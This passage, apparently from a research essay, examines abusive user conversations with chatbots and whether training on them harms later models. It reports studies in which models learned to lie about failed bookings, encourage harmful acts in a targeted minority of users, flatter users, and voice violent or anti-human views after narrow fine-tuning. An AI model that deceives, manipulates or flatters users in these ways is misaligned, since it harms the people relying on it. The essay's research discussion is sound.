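| Write subtly unsafe sentences and call them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The method worked well against crude trolls but made things worse against those in the last row, whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". It depends on the models detecting wrong labels, and a model is likely to miss a veiled insult with no rude words. The training data also had no correctly labelled examples of such insults for the models to learn from.

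Another of their methods scores each message partly by its author's record:

trust = α × score of this message + (1 − α) × average score of the user's other messages

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and an ambiguous message scores 0.6. If the user's other messages average 0.9, the message's trust score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, its trust score is 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would discard it. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, this approach identified poor messages better than judging each one separately. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot to test whether the filtering improved its replies.

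### What happened when Meta trained on the chats

The next year, Xu, Ju and colleagues used the chats to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). They studied 227,637 conversations and called one "adversarial" if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so a single flagged message was enough in a chat of fewer than 20. They classed 26% of the conversations as adversarial. Paid raters judged 23% of users' messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others. These figures cover inappropriate messages of any kind, so they don't measure how often people insulted the chatbot itself.

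People in adversarial conversations were only somewhat less reliable when they rated replies. When they gave a reply a thumbs up, the paid raters agreed that it was good 81% of the time, compared with 92% in the other conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of these users' feedback was genuine. Discarding all ratings from rude users would therefore lose useful information.

This may help explain why discounting suspicious users had only a small effect on the real ratings. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' ratings alone, it matched paid raters' verdicts on messages 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%, while training on the paid raters' labels instead raised it to 88.8%.

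They also compared several ways to train a smaller version of the chatbot, using the reward model to score its replies:

| Training data added | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| Public dialogue datasets only | 82.9% |
| Also all users' messages | 79.0% |
| Also all the chatbot's own replies | 84.2% |
| Also the chatbot's replies, with users' ratings | 85.1% |
| Also the chatbot's replies, with the reward model's ratings | 90.4% |

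Training the chatbot to imitate its users made it worse. Hostile messages may be part of the reason, but many of the users' messages were also off topic or ignored what the chatbot had said. Xu and colleagues add that the test measured the chatbot's side of a conversation, which may put training on users' messages at a disadvantage.

Rewarding good replies did not make the chatbot safer with hostile users. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then took conversations in which the chatbot had said something unsafe, replaced the unsafe reply with a polite suggestion to change the subject, and trained the chatbot on the new version. They also trained it not to make that suggestion in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, with almost no loss of general quality. The abusive conversations were useful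 because they supplied realistic situations for practising a better answer. The 99.6% figure may be somewhat inflated, since the classifier that judged the replies was trained on data from the same deployment.

For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, Meta discarded positively rated examples from users who had written anything unsafe. Paid raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. But they judged only conversations that Meta considered safe, and the new model differed in several other ways, so it is unclear how much discarding those examples contributed to the improvement.

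BlenderBot 3 also provides little evidence about personas, because Meta didn't randomly vary its name or character. The company's reputation and publicity seem to have mattered more. People were much less adversarial in a small trial before the press covered the launch than they were afterwards, when many wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. Xu and colleagues mention a separate study in which a friendly cartoon face encouraged friendly conversation, but give no figures.

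### Public datasets and web pages

Meta also released about 5.9 million messages from the deployment for other researchers. It removed identifying details and included users' feedback, along with paid raters' labels for about 23,000 messages. Anyone who trains on the collection has to decide for themselves how to handle the abusive messages.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection that Zeng and colleagues audited, keeps messages automatically labeled as toxic, so its users face the same decision about whether to remove them. It has no user identifiers, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from discounting a troll's messages based on their other conversations, so Ju and colleagues' most successful methods would not work on it.

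Zeng and colleagues advise developers to remove duplicates and then screen the opening messages, because both of their detectors flagged more of these than of any other early messages. This finds prepared jailbreaks efficiently but is less suited to removing insults, which become more common later in a conversation. A developer who wants to exclude insults would have to screen every message.

Web pages are harder to control. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* that people sometimes post a chatbot's replies online to share or show off their experiences. Such posts probably over-represent strange and abusive exchanges, because people have less reason to share ordinary ones. Newspapers then quote them. A later model's training data can include accounts of Tay's racist posts or the harassment of Luda even if it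 contains neither chatbot's logs.

Conversations posted online have long been able to end up in training data. The text used to pretrain the larger versions of BlenderBot 3 included Reddit discussions, so it could have contained people's quarrels with older chatbots. A filter for toxic text might remove a pasted string of insults but keep a news article that describes them politely. The person who wrote the insults usually has no say in this, and may not know that someone else has posted them.

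### What developers say now

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information about these practices.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they did not, by default, train on data from companies that build products on their models. If a bank's chatbot "Emma" runs on one of these models, insults to Emma are therefore less likely to reach the model developer's training data than insults to ChatGPT or Claude. The bank may still keep the conversations and use them to improve Emma.

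OpenAI's 2025 terms allowed it to train on a whole conversation if the user rated one of the replies, even if that user had opted out of training. An angry user who clicks the thumbs-down button may therefore submit the insults along with the complaint, perhaps without realising it.

User ratings can have large effects on current models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. It did not blame hostile users, and since the ratings came largely from ordinary people, a filter for trolls would not have prevented the problem.

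Under Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy, the company could use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of rule violations, including by training models for that purpose, even if the user had refused training. Sustained cruelty to Claude has been a violation since November 2026. If the exception for flagged conversations still applies, Anthropic could use a flagged cruel conversation to train a model that detects cruelty.

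But permission to train a detector does not commit Anthropic to keeping abuse out of Claude's own training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained in its 2025 terms how it handled insults when selecting chats to train its main models. Meta, by contrast, published BlenderBot 3's threshold for adversarial conversations and the rule for discarding hostile users' examples. Current developers could disclose as much without revealing anyone's messages. It would be especially useful to know whether they delete abusive conversations or keep them and train the model to reply better.

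## What can a model learn from abusive conversations?

An abusive conversation can teach a model how to insult people, how to answer an insult, or what an angry person will reward. Which of these it learns depends partly on when in training a developer uses the conversation. Researchers have trained models on flattery, bad advice and stories about AI, and found that the effects can spread well beyond the training examples. None of them trained a model specifically on people abusing a chatbot. Meta came closest with BlenderBot 3x, but mixed hostile chats with many ordinary ones.

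### One exchange in three stages

Suppose a user asks Emma, an airline's chatbot, when their flight leaves, and Emma correctly answers Thursday. The user writes, "It's Friday, you useless idiot." Emma replies, "You're right, I'm so sorry, I'm hopeless. It's Friday." The user gives the reply a thumbs-up and later misses the flight.

If a developer uses this text in pretraining, the model learns to predict every word of it. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss:

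L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it, based on the tokens before it. If the model gave "idiot" a 1% chance, that word adds 4.6 to the loss. Training makes the word more likely in that position, and at 10% it would add only 2.3. The same happens to "hopeless" in Emma's reply, so the model learns to write both parts. Learning to write insults also helps the model understand angry people, and does not by itself make it insult its users.

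In fine-tuning, the formula is the same, but the sum usually covers only the tokens of the reply. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), for example, left the system prompt, the user's messages and all earlier turns out of the loss in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A user's "idiot" then adds nothing to the loss, however low the probability the model gave it, so the model isn't trained to insult people. But the insult still comes before the reply, so training on a grovelling reply such as "I'm hopeless" makes that reply more likely after an insult.

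In preference training, the thumbs-up labels Emma's decision to give in as a good reply. Training on that label makes the model more likely to give in than to say something like "I've checked again, and your ticket says Thursday."

Angry users are a minority, so one might expect everyone else's ratings to outweigh theirs. An invented example shows why this may not happen. Suppose the two groups approve of replies at these rates:

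| | Approve of the correct answer | Approve of surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 80% | 50% |
| Angry users | 10% | 70% |

Let *a* be the share of users who are angry. If the model had to treat everyone alike, surrender would win more approval only if

0.6 × a > 0.3 × (1 − a), or a > 1/3

But the model can treat angry users differently, because their insults are in the text it receives. It can answer ordinary users correctly and give in to angry ones, which gets the most approval no matter how rare angry users are.

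### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training can produce this kind of split. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model learned to encourage them.

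Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of therapy users so that only a few rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when those few were 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by what the conversation revealed about them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity no longer showed any difference from the original model, probably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from the 2%.

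An insult could be an equally clear signal, but the simulated users were gullible or dependent, not hostile. Plain insults and threats are also much rarer than 2%. The audit by Zeng and colleagues found them in about one message in 2,700, and Williams and colleagues didn't test a share that low. But at that rate, a service that received a billion messages a day would still collect about 370,000 insults and threats, so a developer who used them all would have plenty of examples.

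The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 makes the general risk more credible. That episode involved real users' ratings, but it doesn't show that hostile users have any special influence.

### Bad replies with wider effects

Research on "emergent misalignment" suggests that Emma's reply could teach a model to behave badly beyond arguments about flights. The term describes a model that behaves badly on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Domingues and colleagues recount the original experiment, in which Jan Betley and his team fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

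In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The closest match to a grovelling reply is a training set of sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. Domingues and colleagues included one such set among 13 that they used to fine-tune eight models. They then asked the models questions from outside each training topic and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

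shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 46%, for example, is a shift of about 0.33. Training on sycophantic answers produced the same average shift, even though Domingues and colleagues excluded sycophancy itself from the average. Training on incorrect financial advice had less than half the effect. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift, so the content of the answers seems to have caused the change.

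Domingues and colleagues chose the most blatant version of each training set, with at least 4,000 examples. Ordinary apologies to angry customers would be milder, and a developer would mix them with many good replies. The effect also varied widely between models, with an average shift across all training sets of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest models, so recent models may resist the effect. But Domingues and colleagues suggest another explanation for Qwen3.8-27B. Their training method adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model, and those weights reached less of this one because of its unusual design.

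The reason given for a reply may matter as much as its content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original research that presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. One interpretation is that a model learns what kind of character would write such a reply. Unlike a security teacher, a character who secretly sabotages someone's code is probably malicious in other ways.

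The experiments in that paper support this interpretation. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same pattern of internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

By the same logic, a model trained on Emma's reply might learn to be someone who says false things to avoid conflict, and that character would also give in to a polite but mistaken doctor. In the same paper, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. People insult chatbots about code, travel and homework, so replies that give in to abuse could do more harm spread across many subjects than the same number in one. Both ideas are plausible,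 but nobody has tested them with replies to abuse.

### Text about how AI behaves

Pretraining can also give a model expectations about how an AI assistant acts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a language model from scratch that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus millions of artificial articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

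The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the AI must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
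| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones changed the model's behaviour in new scenarios. The difference persisted after post-training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

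These results make it plausible that stories about chatbots and abuse influence later models. A model trained on many accounts of chatbots grovelling or snapping at abusive users may learn to predict that an AI assistant will do the same. But the artificial documents described what AI systems decided to do, not how people treated them. Text about abused chatbots is also unlikely to make up anything close to 1% of a training corpus. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading ones, and chose between two written options instead of answering a real user.

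### Evidence that difficult users can help

The main counter-evidence comes from a study of how to make models warm without making them unsafe. Earlier in 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had found that warmer models made more mistakes. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in real conversations to sound warmer and fine-tuned five models on them. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

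Fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. When the team trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did worst when users said they were sad, but users' anger did not significantly change the gap. Warmth may therefore make a model give way more to an unhappy user than to an angry one.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, asked whether warmth itself makes a model less safe or whether the problem lies in the conversations used to teach it. In ordinary conversations, friendly replies usually accompany doing what the user wants. A model trained on them might learn the two together and then cheerfully help with a dangerous request. People low in agreeableness, a personality trait, tend to be sceptical, direct and resistant to social pressure.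 Cheung and Yang thought that conversations with such users might break the link between friendliness and compliance, because they would show a chatbot staying friendly under pressure.

The researchers focused on low agreeableness after a pilot study in which they fine-tuned one model on ten sets of conversations, each with a high or low level of one of five personality traits. Low agreeableness produced the fewest successful jailbreaks. Their first main experiment compared disagreeable conversations with three sets of empathetic dialogue, using 1,431 examples of each. The disagreeable conversations lowered the rate of successful jailbreaks in all four models tested, by 2 to 43 percentage points. One of the empathetic sets raised the rate in three of the models, by up to 35 points. But the four sets came from different sources and differed in many ways besides the users' manner.

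The second experiment controlled for this by starting from a single collection of real conversations, which GPT-4o rewrote in three ways. In the first version, only the chatbot's replies were warmer; in the second, only the users' messages were blunter; and in the third, the users were blunter and the replies were both warm and calming. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models on about 3,000 conversations of each kind and gave them 300 harmful requests. The table shows how many the models failed to refuse.

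| Model | No extra training | Warm replies only | Blunt users only | Blunt users and warm, calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| Average | 58.7% | 48.3% | 27.1% | 34.5% |

Training on blunt users paired with calming replies led to fewer jailbreaks than training on warm replies alone in all four models. After Cheung and Yang corrected for making four comparisons, only the difference for Llama was statistically significant. Compared with no extra training, the pairing greatly reduced jailbreaks in two models and slightly increased them in the other two.

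The calming replies don't seem to have caused most of the improvement, since three of the four models had their lowest jailbreak rate with blunt users and the original replies. The calming replies mainly preserved warmth. Blunt users with the original replies left two models colder than before, while blunt users with the calming replies made all four warmer.

In a third experiment, which used 1,000 mental health conversations, the pairing again led to fewer jailbreaks than warm replies alone, by 8 to 27 points. A second safety test, which included persuasion and other tricks, gave mostly the same result. The exception was Qwen in the experiment with real conversations, where 37.7% of its responses were harmful after the pairing and 32.1% after warm replies alone.

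Cheung and Yang may have overestimated the benefit of calming replies because of how they counted jailbreaks. Their software treated a response as a refusal if it contained one of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A model trained to calm people down may apologise more often, and the software could have counted an apology followed by harmful instructions as a refusal. This error is less likely to explain the result for blunt users alone, because those conversations kept their original replies.

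The experiments also provide only limited evidence about abuse. Cheung and Yang told GPT-4o to make users sceptical, direct and "more blunt and critical when appropriate". A typical result might be "Skip the waffle and tell me how to convert this file", which is much milder than a threat or a sexual demand. Cheung and Yang measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether they stuck to a correct answer.

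Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model learns only bad behavior from hostile messages. Training on blunt messages made these models safer, even though the examples contained no harmful requests. Abusive conversations could be similarly useful if the replies stay calm and correct.

Four sets of training conversations could separate the effect of the insult from that of the reply. A researcher would start with conversations in which the chatbot is right and the user objects, and write a polite and an abusive version of each objection. Each version would get two replies, one that gives in and one that calmly repeats the correct answer. After fine-tuning one copy of a model on each combination, the researcher could count how often each copy abandons correct answers. If the insults themselves do harm, both copies trained on abuse should do worse than their polite counterparts.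 Both copies trained on giving in should do worse than the other two if the reply matters most.

### What to do with the conversations

The simplest remedy is to discard abusive conversations, but detecting them is hard. Zeng and colleagues advise against relying on a moderation classifier alone. In their audit, requiring both the classifier's harassment labels and the word patterns to flag a message raised precision to 35%, so about 65% of the messages a developer discarded would still not be hostile toward the model. Among messages that only the harassment labels flagged, about 92% were not hostile toward the model.

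Requiring both detectors to agree would also leave in the data about 92% of the genuine cases of mistreatment that at least one of them had flagged. Discarding every message that either detector flagged would remove all of these cases, along with about 31,500 messages that weren't mistreatment.

How much these mistakes matter depends on which conversations the developer loses. Most of the false alarms with both flags were erotica and role-play full of swearing, which many developers would gladly discard. It is worse to lose a conversation in which someone swears at a broken program and then gets good help, because that conversation shows the model how to deal with frustration. Discarding every real insult also removes such examples. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples, many of which described an AI considering the bad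 option and rejecting it.

Filtering can also let subtler problems develop. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which their model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by citing bad weather in New York. Mixing in safety examples wasn't particularly effective, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

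Rewriting the chatbot's replies keeps the hostile messages but changes what the model learns to say. Meta did this successfully with BlenderBot 3x's unsafe replies. The quality of the rewrites can be kept acceptable, at least for mild rudeness. When Cheung and Yang checked 100 of their rewritten conversations, at least 95% met each of three criteria: the user's manner, the tone of the reply and whether the content had stayed the same.

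But a rewriter who only makes replies warmer could reproduce the problem that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Emma's reply should become something like "I can see this is frustrating. I've checked again, and your ticket says Thursday." The rewriter needs to see the ticket to write that, because someone who sees only the conversation might believe the user and repeat the same mistake in kinder words.

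Discounting hostile users' ratings addresses a different problem, because it changes what preference training rewards. Meta's experience with BlenderBot 3 is a reason for caution, since most approval from users in hostile conversations was deserved. Partial discounting may also achieve little. In the earlier example, if angry users' ratings counted half as much, those users would have to make up half of all users, not a third, before giving in to everyone increased the model's reward. But giving in only to angry users would still get the most approval, because they would still prefer it. A better fix is to ignore their approval in such conversations and have someone who can check the facts rate the replies.

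A newer method looks inside the model. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can use it to find training examples likely to change a model's character. They compare the model's activity on the example with its normal activity and measure the difference along the vector:

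score = (activity on the training reply − activity on the model's own reply) · v

Here v is the persona vector, and the dot product measures only the part of the difference that lies along v. Emma's grovelling reply should get a high score for sycophancy even though it contains no rude words, so this method could catch examples that a toxicity filter would miss.

The method is limited because developers have to decide in advance which traits to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of training a model on false facts. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two for every fact, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was a clean sign of misalignment. They also point out that such a detector can't flag a problem nobody has anticipated. A developer who screened abusive conversations for sycophancy and hostility could miss, for example, a habit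 of ending conversations too early.

Developers can also add the persona vector during fine-tuning, which is meant to reduce how much the model's own character changes to fit the examples. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on examples of unwanted traits without the vector raised the share of responses showing the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the vector suppressed only part of that increase. It also affected whether models refused harmful requests, mostly for the better.

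Rewriting the reply seems the best option for most abusive conversations, because it keeps a realistic insult and pairs it with an answer worth learning. It takes more work than filtering, so a developer could use persona vectors to decide which replies need it most. Discarding makes more sense for conversations from which a model would learn nothing useful, such as repeated copies of the same jailbreak.

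### From one persona to the next model

If a persona attracts abuse and developers train on the resulting conversations, the abuse could influence the next model, which might then attract more abuse. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The persona changes who keeps using the chatbot | Shown for warmth | In a randomised test, a warmer persona brought back more people who had come to socialise. Nobody has run a similar test of gender. |
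| The persona changes how much abuse the chatbot receives | Plausible | Female chatbots received more sexual comments in old logs, but those chatbots differed in other ways too. |
| The audience changes what the logs contain | Shown by observation | Harassment in first messages varied much more between models than harassment after a reply. |
| Abusive conversations enter training | Shown for BlenderBot 3x, plausible for current models | Several companies train on chats by default, but they rarely describe their filters. |
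| Abusive conversations change the next model | Untested | Flattery, bad advice and stories about AI can all change a model. Blunt users made some models safer. |
| The changed model attracts more abuse | Untested | Users are more often hostile after an apology, but models that apologise more receive less harassment overall. |

The loop can continue even if the next model has a different persona. If an operator's chatbot "Emma" receives most of the abuse and a developer trains a model on her conversations, any grovelling the model learns could also appear when it plays "Max".

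Even if every link turned out to be real, the loop might be weak. Suppose a persona causes 10 extra abusive messages per 10,000, and training on them causes a fraction *g* of that number in the next generation. If *g* stays the same, the total extra abuse approaches

10 + 10g + 10g² + … = 10 / (1 − g)

If *g* is 0.2, abuse levels off at 12.5 extra messages, slightly more than the persona caused by itself. Abuse would keep growing only if *g* were 1 or more, meaning that each generation's abuse caused at least as much in the next. If developers trained on good replies to abuse, *g* could be negative, meaning that abuse of one model made the next one better at preventing it.

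A company with a popular chatbot could estimate *g*. It would fine-tune one copy of a model on Emma's conversations and another on the same number of Max's, then give both copies the same neutral name and randomly assign new users to them. Any difference in hostility after the first reply would come from what the two copies had learned.
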